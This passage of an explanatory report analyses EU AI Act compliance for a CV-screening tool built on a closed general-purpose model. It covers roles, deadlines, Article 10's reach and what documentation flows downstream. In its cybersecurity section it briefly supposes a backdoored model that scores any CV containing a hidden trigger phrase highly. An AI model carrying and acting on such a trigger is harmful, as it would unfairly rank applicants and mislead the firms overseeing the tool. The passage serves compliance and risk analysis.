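# Verifying compliance with the EU AI Act when a model's training data and weights are closed

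## The AI Act's roles, dates and duties, and what a closed model hides

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act regulates AI systems, such as a diagnostic tool or a chatbot, according to the risk their use poses. It separately regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which among other things postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

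Many AI products run on a model that another company trained. Often that model is closed, meaning its developer does not share the training data or the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves). Customers send inputs and receive outputs. The companies that build and use such products still have legal duties, some of which depend on what the model is and how its developer made it.

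An employer might buy a CV-screening tool that compares each CV with the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The software firm that sells the tool uses a model provider's frontier model rather than training its own language model. Its code adds instructions to each CV, sends the text to the model through the provider's API (an interface that lets one program call another), and converts the reply into a score. The employer sees only the scores, the software firm sees its own instructions and the model's replies, and only the model provider can see the model itself.

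### Three companies, three roles

Under Article 3 of the Act, the employer is the deployer, because it uses an AI system under its authority in its professional activity. The software firm is a provider, because it develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. More exactly, it is a downstream provider, because it builds on someone else's model. The company behind the frontier model is the model provider, under the same definition with "general-purpose AI model" in place of "AI system" (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls the firm in the middle an "integrator" and gives a nearly identical example, a software firm that integrates a foundation model into an HR screening system. It adds that one large company can hold all the roles at once.

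The Act applies to a provider outside Europe that offers its model in the Union, even if its servers are elsewhere. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as "placed on the market" when its provider first offers it in the Union, whether through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot or a download. A provider from a third country must also appoint a representative in the Union before offering the model there.

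Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, and recruitment is one of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard also places filtering applications and screening CVs under the Annex's employment heading. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that, under the draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes that decision. Some tools may qualify for exceptions, but a tool that determines which CVs a recruiter reads first is unlikely to.

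The duties depend on the role. The software firm must manage risks, write technical documentation, design the tool for human oversight, and put it through a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell workers' representatives, affected workers and applicants that it uses the tool. The model provider must supply documentation, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. It has further duties if the model falls in the Act's systemic-risk category, which covers the most capable models.

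### How a company changes role

These roles can change. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider, with all a provider's obligations, if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case. If the employer is a staffing group that offers the tool to clients under its own trademark, it becomes a provider, although the companies may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

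Substantial modification is harder to recognise. Article 3 defines it as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For example, the employer's IT department might connect the tool to its mail system so that everyone below a certain score receives an automatic rejection. The employer may have made a substantial modification if the software firm's assessment assumed that a recruiter would look at every application, but perhaps not if the firm had planned for automatic rejection. Whether the change counts therefore depends partly on the firm's conformity assessment, which the employer may never have read.

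The change-of-purpose rule could apply to employers that never buy a recruitment tool. An HR manager with a subscription to a general chatbot might paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five. If the chatbot was not already a high-risk system, the employer has arguably modified its purpose and become the provider of a high-risk one. Whether it was already high-risk depends on how its provider presented it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider markets it for every kind of task without consistently excluding those uses. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and sales material promote it. The chatbot's marketing could therefore determine whether the employer or the chatbot company has the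 provider's duties. The draft is not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

In all of these cases the original supplier ceases to be the provider of that particular system, though it may owe its successor cooperation.

Article 25(1) concerns systems, so changes to the underlying model follow a different test. If the software firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on past hiring decisions, the European Commission regards the firm as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute, or amount of calculation, used to train the original model.

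Reaching that threshold would take a great deal of data. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so the firm would have to train the model on roughly a third as much data as its developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that means 5 trillion tokens, or five billion CVs at a thousand tokens each. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional. Those who do cross the threshold have to document only their own modification and the data they used for it, but if the original model carries systemic risk, they also take on the systemic-risk duties.

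To apply the test, the modifier needs to know the original compute, which the developer of a closed model may not disclose. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If the original training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a modifier who knows this, but about 3.3 × 10^24, five times lower, for one who cannot know or estimate it.

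It can also be unclear who modified the model. With many closed models, the customer uploads examples to a fine-tuning service and the weights never leave the model provider's machines. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. That would weigh against treating the software firm as the modifier.

A software firm can become the provider of a model it did not train. Suppose a developer supplies its model only outside the Union, and a software firm there builds it into a CV-screening tool and sells the tool in the Union. The Commission then treats the model as placed on the Union market together with the tool, and the developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union, including integration into systems meant for the Union,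 the software firm counts as the model's provider. It would then owe documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary, which it probably could not produce for a closed model without the developer's help. A software firm therefore has good reason to read the territorial clauses in its model licence first.

### When the duties start

The Omnibus left the duties of model providers largely unchanged but changed the dates of the high-risk rules. The dates below follow the amended Article 113, as reproduced from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

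| Date | What starts | In the CV-screening example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions | The three roles exist in law |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, as yet without fines | A provider launching a new model owes documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | The Commission can act against the model provider |
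| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | An older model behind the tool must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | The software firm's and the employer's high-risk duties begin |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I | No effect on the CV tool; relevant to, say, AI in robot-assisted surgery |

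*EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports the start of enforcement in August 2026 and gives the grace period for older models.

Article 25 does not yet apply, because it belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III and the amended Article 113 gives Sections 1 to 3 the two later dates. For a recruitment tool, the rules on rebranding, modification and change of purpose start on 2 December 2027, as does the supplier's duty to cooperate. The one-third test for modified models is an interpretation of the chapter on models, which has applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page. A company can therefore already become a model provider by modifying a model, but it cannot yet become a system provider under Article 25.

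Some tools will stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft guidelines still cite the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. The new wording is slightly imprecise, because different parts of Chapter III apply from different dates, but for recruitment the natural reading is 2 December 2027. A software firm that sells its tool before then and leaves the design alone may have no obligations under these rules. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The article does not specify whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant design change,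 which matters greatly for a product that is mostly a wrapper around someone else's model.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. The standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. For those models it points instead to the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which does not bring the same presumption.

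### What "closed" means

A closed model hides several different things, and they matter for different reasons.

Without a model's weights, an outsider cannot examine its internal workings, run it on their own machines, or keep a copy for later comparison. The training data would show whether the model learned from copyrighted books, personal data, or the questions a customer now uses to test it. The training process includes how the developer filtered the data, how much compute it used, and which answers it rewarded when shaping the model's behaviour. A provider may also publish only some of its internal test results, so a customer who reads a favourable figure for fairness between demographic groups cannot tell how many other tests the provider ran.

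The remaining two items, system prompts and version changes, concern the service around the model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that accompanies every input. The software firm writes one for its tool ("score this candidate from 1 to 10 against the following criteria"), which the employer may never see. The model provider may add its own instructions or filters, which the software firm may never see. The provider can also change the model's weights without changing the name the software firm uses to call it, so two identical CVs sent in March and in June may go to different models. Some providers offer fixed versions, but they also retire them, and customers must rely on the provider's assurance that a fixed version hasn't changed.

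"Closed" is thus relative to an observer. To the employer, the software firm's prompt and scoring code are as invisible as the weights.

OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are fully closed, and customers can reach them only through the companies' own services or those of their partners. The French company Mistral has released many open-weight models, publishing their weights but not their training data. A software firm can download one of these, freeze the version and test it as thoroughly as it likes, including by examining its internals, but it still won't know what data the model learned from. Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, is fully open. Its developers published the weights, training data, code and details of the method, so outsiders can search the data directly.

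Companies further down the supply chain do not always benefit from a model's openness. If the software firm runs an open-weight model through a hosting company, it is again sending text to an interface and relying on someone else's statement about which model is running. An employer that buys a tool built on Apertus gains nothing from the published data unless it knows that the tool uses Apertus, which version it uses, and what further training that version has had.

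### Three different claims

A sales brochure may describe the CV-screening tool as "AI Act compliant". That phrase can mean any of three things:

1. The employer, in using the tool, meets the duties of a deployer.
2. The tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and the software firm has met its duties as provider.
3. The model provider has met its duties for the model on which the tool runs.

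Each claim can be true while the others are false. The model provider may have faultless documentation and a sound copyright policy, while the software firm's prompt leads the model to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment. The model's documentation would not reveal this. Tests may show that the tool ranks applicants accurately and fairly even though the model provider never adopted a copyright policy. Both suppliers may meet their obligations while the employer breaks the law by telling no one about the tool and assigning its oversight to an untrained intern. An employer may also follow the tool's instructions exactly, even though the tool should never have passed its conformity assessment.

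The claims are connected. The software firm needs information about the model to assess its own tool, and Teichmann describes an "information pipeline" that depends heavily on the quality and completeness of the upstream company's documentation. That information supports the second claim but isn't enough to establish it, because the software firm still has to show how the model performs on CVs, under the firm's own prompt and in the version it uses. The employer uses the software firm's instructions to monitor the tool, so a gap in the upstream documentation can affect both the software firm's assessment and the employer's monitoring without either of them noticing.

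In December 2026, the model provider's duties are in force and the Commission can enforce them, but the high-risk duties behind the first two claims do not apply for another year. Until then, a vendor that calls a recruitment tool compliant with the Act's high-risk rules is describing its preparations for them.

A buyer also has to ask what supports each of the three claims. The software firm may have a document in which the model provider states that it removed personal data from its training set. It may have a contract that requires the provider to pay if that statement is false. Or it may have findings from an independent examiner who had enough access to the data to discover a false statement. A provider can sign the first two without anyone outside the company having looked at the data.

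## Which duties depend on facts only the model developer holds

The software firm behind the CV-screening tool has to show that the whole tool meets the high-risk requirements, including the part that runs on another company's model. Many of these requirements concern how the tool behaves, which the firm can test. Others concern how the model provider developed the model, and the firm depends on the provider for that information.

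Two papers help identify which duties depend on facts only the model developer holds. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, lists what suppliers may need to tell the provider of a high-risk system under six of the Act's articles. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and offers the list as a starting point for discussion. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Their example is a recruitment system that, like the tool here, uses a third party's model without training it further. They also mark some kinds of evidence that a firm can produce only with an open model.

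### The software firm's duties

Article 9 requires the firm to identify the tool's known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. For this article, Schnurr lists the following information about the model: its intended purpose, the risks its provider has identified, the measures the provider took against them, and the scope of its testing. The firm can discover many hiring risks without this information. Punzi and colleagues suggest comparing scores across demographic and linguistic groups and simulating varied applicants, which requires only the model's replies. But the firm cannot reconstruct the failures the model provider has already seen.

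Article 9 covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced through the system's design or adequate technical information, so it may not cover a flaw in the model that the firm can neither see nor fix. But the overall remaining risk must still be acceptable, and the firm cannot easily judge that if it doesn't know about the flaw.

The technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV is harder because it partly covers how the system was developed, including any pre-trained components and, where relevant, the training data and its origin. The firm can describe its own prompt, code and tests, but for the model it depends on whatever documentation the model provider supplies. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the firm can see the whole computation behind a score, including the subtasks that third-party components perform, and with a closed model the firm can't. Smaller companies may use a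 simplified form, but they would still lack the missing facts.

Under Article 12, the tool must be able to record events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened. The firm can log each CV it sends, the reply, the time, and the name of the model it requested. It cannot log what happens on the model provider's machines, such as a filter altering a reply or new weights running under an old name. Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose whether they keep their own logs, and share relevant ones when the firm suspects a risk. Article 19 requires the firm to keep logs only if it controls them.

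The instructions for use under Article 13 must state the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The firm can establish most of this by testing. The instructions must also state the tool's expected lifetime, which may depend on when the model provider retires the version the tool uses.

Where applicable, the instructions must also help the employer interpret a score. With any model, the firm can delete parts of a CV and see how the score changes. Punzi and colleagues list other methods only for open models. One of these, feature attribution applied to the model's internal representations of text, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the result.

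Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life. Schnurr notes that the firm can in principle test the finished system's performance independently, although the supplier's results would help it find the causes of any weakness. The information Schnurr lists here includes:

- the model's average performance, and how it varies across inputs, contexts and time;
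- events that could make it worse;
- how the supplier measured performance, and how much it tested;
- possible errors, vulnerabilities and safeguards;
- updates and patches.

Some of this is sensitive, because attackers could exploit it.

Cybersecurity is also harder to test from outside. Article 15 mentions attacks in which someone manipulates the training data or a pre-trained component. Suppose an attacker taught the model to give top marks to any CV containing an odd phrase. The firm's tests would miss this unless one of its test CVs contained the phrase. The model provider might not know about it either.

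Once the tool is on the market, Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on its performance. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action. Serious incidents include infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could qualify. The firm may notice that rankings have shifted without knowing whether its own prompt or a change to the model caused the shift. It is also unlikely to know whether another of the model developer's customers has a product with the same fault.

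For these two articles, Schnurr therefore includes significant changes, newly found risks, patches, and incidents in other systems that use the same model. Schnurr adds that Article 73 does not itself require suppliers to help investigate an incident. Any such duty has to come from Article 25(4), which requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the firm needs.

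The table below sets out the result for each duty. "From outside" means by sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

| Duty | Fact needed | Who holds it | Can the firm observe it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Hiring risks; failures the model provider has already found | Firm, through testing; model provider | Hiring risks largely; the provider's findings no |
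| Data governance (Art. 10) | Quality of the test CVs; content and bias checks of the model's training data, if the article covers it | Firm; model provider | Test CVs yes; training data hardly at all |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11, Annex IV) | How each company built its part, and with what data | Firm for the tool; model provider for the model | Not for the model |
| Logging (Art. 12) | Inputs, replies and times; the weights and filters behind each reply | Firm; model provider | Its own traffic yes; the rest no |
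| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Accuracy, limits and performance by group; retirement date of the model version | Firm, through testing; model provider | Mostly, but not the retirement date |
| Accuracy and robustness (Art. 15) | Performance of the finished tool | Firm, through testing | Yes, for the version it tests |
| Cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Manipulated data or weights; known vulnerabilities | Model provider, if anyone | Rarely |
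| Monitoring (Art. 72) | Shifts in performance; changes and new faults in the model | Firm; model provider | Shifts yes, causes seldom |
| Incident reports (Art. 73) | What happened and why; similar incidents elsewhere | Firm; model provider | The incident often, its cause seldom |

In practice, a firm may be further removed from the facts than the table suggests. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. A firm that builds on Copilot gets its information from Microsoft, which may not have full access to information about the model.

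Some facts may not be available from anyone. The model provider could search its training data for patterns that associate engineering with men, but may never have done so. Even with the data and the weights, it can be hard to explain why one CV scored 6 and another 7. Punzi and colleagues distinguish corporate secrecy from the technical opacity that remains in open-source models, and disclosure would remove only the secrecy.

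### Does Article 10 cover the model's pre-training data?

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to suit the system's intended purpose, represent the people concerned well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them.

The difficulty is pre-training data, the mostly general text from which a language model first learns. If Article 10 covers this data, the software firm is responsible for trillions of words it has never seen. If it doesn't, and the firm does no training of its own, the firm is responsible only for the CVs it uses in testing.

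The wide reading starts from the definition of training data, which the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke gives as data that trains an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters". A model's weights are learnable parameters, and they become part of the tool. Article 10 also applies to systems that use techniques involving the training of AI models, without specifying who must have done the training.

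*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) applies this reading to AutoRa, an imaginary university admissions system that ranks applicants by repeatedly asking a general-purpose model to compare two of them. The paper argues that the data requirements depend on the system's purpose, so they apply even though AutoRa uses a general-purpose model. AutoRa's provider would therefore have to examine the training data for bias and take countermeasures. According to the paper, the provider probably could not do so, because most model providers are likely to cite trade secrets and disclose as little as possible. The paper nevertheless gives a reason for the rule: the law would protect people less well if companies were responsible only for the parts they built themselves.

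Fine-tuning would not solve the problem. AutoRa's provider fine-tunes the model on five years of admissions decisions and can check those for quality. But *AI Act for the Working Programmer* points out that it is hard to tell what the model retains from its earlier training, and that fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards even when the new data is harmless. If a recruitment firm fine-tuned a model on past hiring decisions, those decisions would also be new training data, which Article 10 covers on any reading. If the employer had rarely hired women as engineers, the model could learn to continue that pattern.

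The narrow reading relies on Article 10's statement that the quality criteria apply "whenever such data sets are used", since the software firm used no training data. Article 10(6) adds that the criteria apply only to testing data if a system is developed without techniques involving the training of models. Article 15 mentions "pre-trained components" but Article 10 does not, which suggests that the legislators could have included them in Article 10 if they had wanted to.

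*Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 automated checks, takes this view. It argues that, in the common case, an organisation that deploys someone else's model neither controls the training data nor has to document it, and should rely largely on what the model provider supplies. Punzi and colleagues do not argue for the narrow reading, but their Article 10 checklist fits it, because the items on data sets concern testing data. For instance, the firm has to explain where its test CVs came from, who labelled them, and whether there are enough to give statistically meaningful results for each group. Teichmann offers some support in principle by assigning the curation of training data to model developers, who control it, but this argument rests on the Act's structure rather than the wording of Article 10.

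The narrow reading has weaknesses too. Article 10(6) may be meant for systems without machine learning, such as a program that applies hand-written rules, and a tool built around a language model fits that description poorly. The reading could also leave no one responsible for checking whether the pre-training data suits recruitment. The model provider has its own documentation duties, but it trains the model for general use and may not know that a customer is using it to rank job applicants.

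Schnurr's list points to a compromise. Where a supplier has trained a model, Schnurr suggests that it describe the training, validation and testing data separately. The description would cover:

- the type and general content of the data;
- any quality checks and bias corrections;
- how the supplier managed the data at each stage;
- where available, quality metrics, records of the data's composition, known gaps and the results of bias assessments.

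This treats pre-training data as relevant to Article 10 but requires the supplier to describe it rather than hand it over. The software firm would have to obtain the description, look for gaps that matter in recruitment, and compensate for them where it can.

The choice of reading determines what a firm needs in order to use a closed model for recruitment. On the wide reading, it could hardly use one unless the model provider opened its training data or had someone examine it on the firm's behalf. The same problem would arise with Mistral's open-weight models, whose training data is also unpublished. A firm using the fully open Apertus could at least search the data, but it would still have to argue that a general text collection is representative of job applicants. On the compromise reading, the firm needs a reasonably informative supplier, and on the narrow reading it needs a good set of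 test CVs.

The strictest version of the wide reading seems unlikely to prevail. Article 25(4) expressly covers AI models that third parties supply for high-risk systems, which would make little sense if almost none of those models could lawfully be used in such systems. But the article also suggests that the software firm needs some information about the model, so it supports the compromise more than it supports the narrow reading.

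No authority has settled the question, and Article 10 does not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission announces further guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves but notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission missed its February deadline for the classification guidelines and published the draft in May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). Meanwhile, a cautious software firm would ask the model provider for a description of the data, record any refusal, and test its tool thoroughly.

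### What the employer needs to know

The employer's duties depend much less on how the model was made. Article 26 requires it to arrange oversight, keep logs, inform workers and applicants, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It can do all of this without knowing who trained the model.

The employer needs clear instructions both to use the tool properly and to monitor it. If the instructions state the expected accuracy and describe warning signs, the employer can compare them with its own experience, for example by checking whether recruiters keep overruling the tool for the same kind of applicant. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities, even if it hasn't found the cause.

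Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that screened applicants with the tool would have to assess it, but an ordinary private employer would not.

The council would describe its hiring process, how long and how often it will use the tool, who may be affected, how staff will oversee the tool, and what happens if something goes wrong. It already knows these things. It must also describe the specific risks of harm, taking into account what the software firm has told it, so a gap in the firm's knowledge of the model could carry over into the council's assessment. In similar cases, the council may reuse an assessment by the firm, but that would contain the same gap.

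The disclosure rules in Article 50 are easier still, and those relevant here do not depend on the model's training data. For deployers, they mainly concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published AI-generated text, so an employer that only ranks CVs has little to do. If the software firm added a chatbot to interview applicants, the firm would have to design it so that applicants knew they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious.

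The right to an explanation in Article 86 could be harder to satisfy. An applicant entitled to an explanation can ask what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer can describe its criteria and how its recruiter used the ranking. If the applicant asks why the tool gave a score of 4, the employer can offer only what it and the software firm have learned from testing. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* notes that the scope of Article 86 is controversial and that the article may indirectly require providers to make their systems' decisions explainable.

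### What data protection law adds

Data protection law can require a company to ask how a model was developed even where the AI Act does not. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides why and how to process personal data (a "controller") must be able to show that its processing is lawful. An employer is normally the controller of its applicants' CVs.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considered what happens if a developer trains a model unlawfully and another company then deploys it. The answer depends partly on whether the model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is no more than an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, by any means they are reasonably likely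 to use.

If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not make the later processing of CVs unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the controller deploying it should assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The Board suggests considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The depth of the assessment depends on the risks to the people whose data the model contains.

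An employer can look up published decisions against a developer, but it usually can't establish for itself where a closed model's data came from. It could ask the model about named people, but getting no personal data back would not show that the model contained none. Like the compromise reading of Article 10, the Opinion thus requires reasonable enquiries but not inspection of the data.

The employer also cannot rely on the software firm's paperwork alone. When a high-risk system processes personal data, its EU declaration of conformity includes a statement that the system complies with data protection law. The Board considers that authorities may take this self-declaration into account, but that it may not be conclusive.

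Regulators can also approach developers directly. On 8 October 2026 the UK Information Commission published its expectations for developers of generative AI models and reported commitments from the largest model providers to improve data protection. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that the UK and EU guidance broadly align but differ in practical detail, documentation requirements and the treatment of special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The UK expectations do not determine what a deployer in the EU has to check.

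### What stays hidden in the CV-screening tool

Suppose the software firm collects 2,000 realistic, unpublished CVs and asks experienced recruiters to rate them. It finds that the tool gives low scores to applicants with career breaks. The firm changes the prompt, removes employment dates where they are irrelevant, and tests again. It has now done much of the work for Articles 9, 13 and 15, and for Article 10 on the narrow reading, without learning anything about the model's training.

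It then runs fifty of the CVs through the tool every night, several times each because scores can vary by chance. One morning the scores for applicants with foreign degrees have fallen sharply, although the firm has changed nothing. The firm can suspend the tool, warn employers and, if the incident is serious, report it. But its logs show the same model name as the day before, and it cannot tell whether the model provider changed the weights, a filter or something else.

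Even with careful testing and good records, the firm cannot establish the following facts for itself:

- what the pre-training data contained, including any personal data, CVs or published test questions (Articles 10 and 11, and data protection law);
- how the model provider filtered that data, and which answers it rewarded in later training (Articles 10 and 11);
- what failures the provider found but did not disclose (Articles 9 and 15);
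- which weights, filters and hidden instructions produced a particular score (Articles 12 and 73);
- whether someone manipulated the model in a way that ordinary CVs do not reveal (Article 15);
- what faults other customers have reported (Articles 72 and 73).

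## The technical documentation that model developers pass downstream

Some of these facts should reach the software firm in writing. Article 53(1) of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two files about it. The fuller file is for authorities, who can request it through the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The shorter file is for downstream providers. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the fuller file, and Annex XII lists those of the shorter one.

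The downstream file is for companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so the software firm can ask for it before choosing a model. However, an older model still in its grace period may lawfully have no file yet.

### What the shorter file leaves out

In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, both annexes cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, distribution, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output. The downstream file also includes practical details that Annex XI does not list, such as the maximum input length and the versions of any software the model needs.

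The downstream file contains much less about how the provider made the model. For data, both files must give the type, the provenance, and the methods of curation, such as cleaning and filtering. Only the authorities' file must also include:

- the number of data points, their scope and their main characteristics;
- how the provider obtained and selected the data;
- measures to detect unsuitable sources;
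- methods to detect identifiable biases.

For a recruitment tool, the most serious omission is probably the methods for detecting bias. The software firm needs them if Article 10 covers pre-training data, and they would help with its risk management in either case.

The authorities' file must also include the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise. Annex XII does not require any of this, or the amount of compute used for training, which a firm that fine-tunes the model needs for the one-third test.

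Article 53(1)(a) requires the documentation kept for authorities to include the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI specifies what to report only for models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must describe their evaluation methods, results and metrics, and any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Annex XII does not mention test results.

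But Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the downstream documentation to give readers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. The software firm could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without seeing test results. The model provider could reply that the same provision protects its trade secrets and confidential business information. The Act does not specify whether the firm's need for understanding or the provider's confidentiality takes priority.

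### The Model Documentation Form

Most large providers follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Its transparency chapter, available through the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two files. Boxes beside each field show who may receive the entry. The word counts below are the Form's recommendations.

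| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model name, versions covered, release dates, any model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model, with reasons (100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
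| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means, hardware and software for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for design choices (600 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data (tick boxes) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data processing, such as cleaning (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
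| How the provider obtained and selected data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against unsuitable data and bias (600 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time and compute | Yes | Less precisely | No |
| Energy use | Yes | Yes | No |

The Form gives downstream providers less detail about a model's size than the Act appears to require. Annex XII calls for the number of parameters, but the Form offers only a range, and the highest range is "more than one trillion". The Form also has no field for test results, even in the information meant for the AI Office. A separate chapter of the Code covers the evaluation of models with systemic risk.

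Downstream providers should receive their part of the Form without having to ask. Authorities receive theirs only on request, and only the items they strictly need. A national authority must request them through the AI Office, for example when assessing a high-risk tool built on another company's model. An authority investigating the CV-screening tool could therefore read about the model's bias checks even though the firm that built the tool could not.

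The software firm can ask for more than the Form contains. Signatories of the Code agree to publish contact details and to supply additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or meet its own obligations. They must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. They can still refuse to disclose trade secrets.

Signatories must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when they release a new version of the model, and keep old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market. They also commit to controlling the documentation's quality and protecting it from unintended alteration, and all of these checks are internal.

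### Who signed the Code, and what a signature proves

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. An April list had 28 names. By September, eight of those were no longer listed, none of them a major model developer, and one company had been added.

xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its documentation duties. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that have not signed still owe both files, unless the open-source exemption applies.

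Article 53(4) lets model providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, under the Code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

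A signature is useful to the software firm mainly because it commits the provider to the 14-day deadline and a standard set of fields. It does not show that the provider has completed the Form for the model the firm uses, or that the entries are true.

### Why the employer does not receive the file

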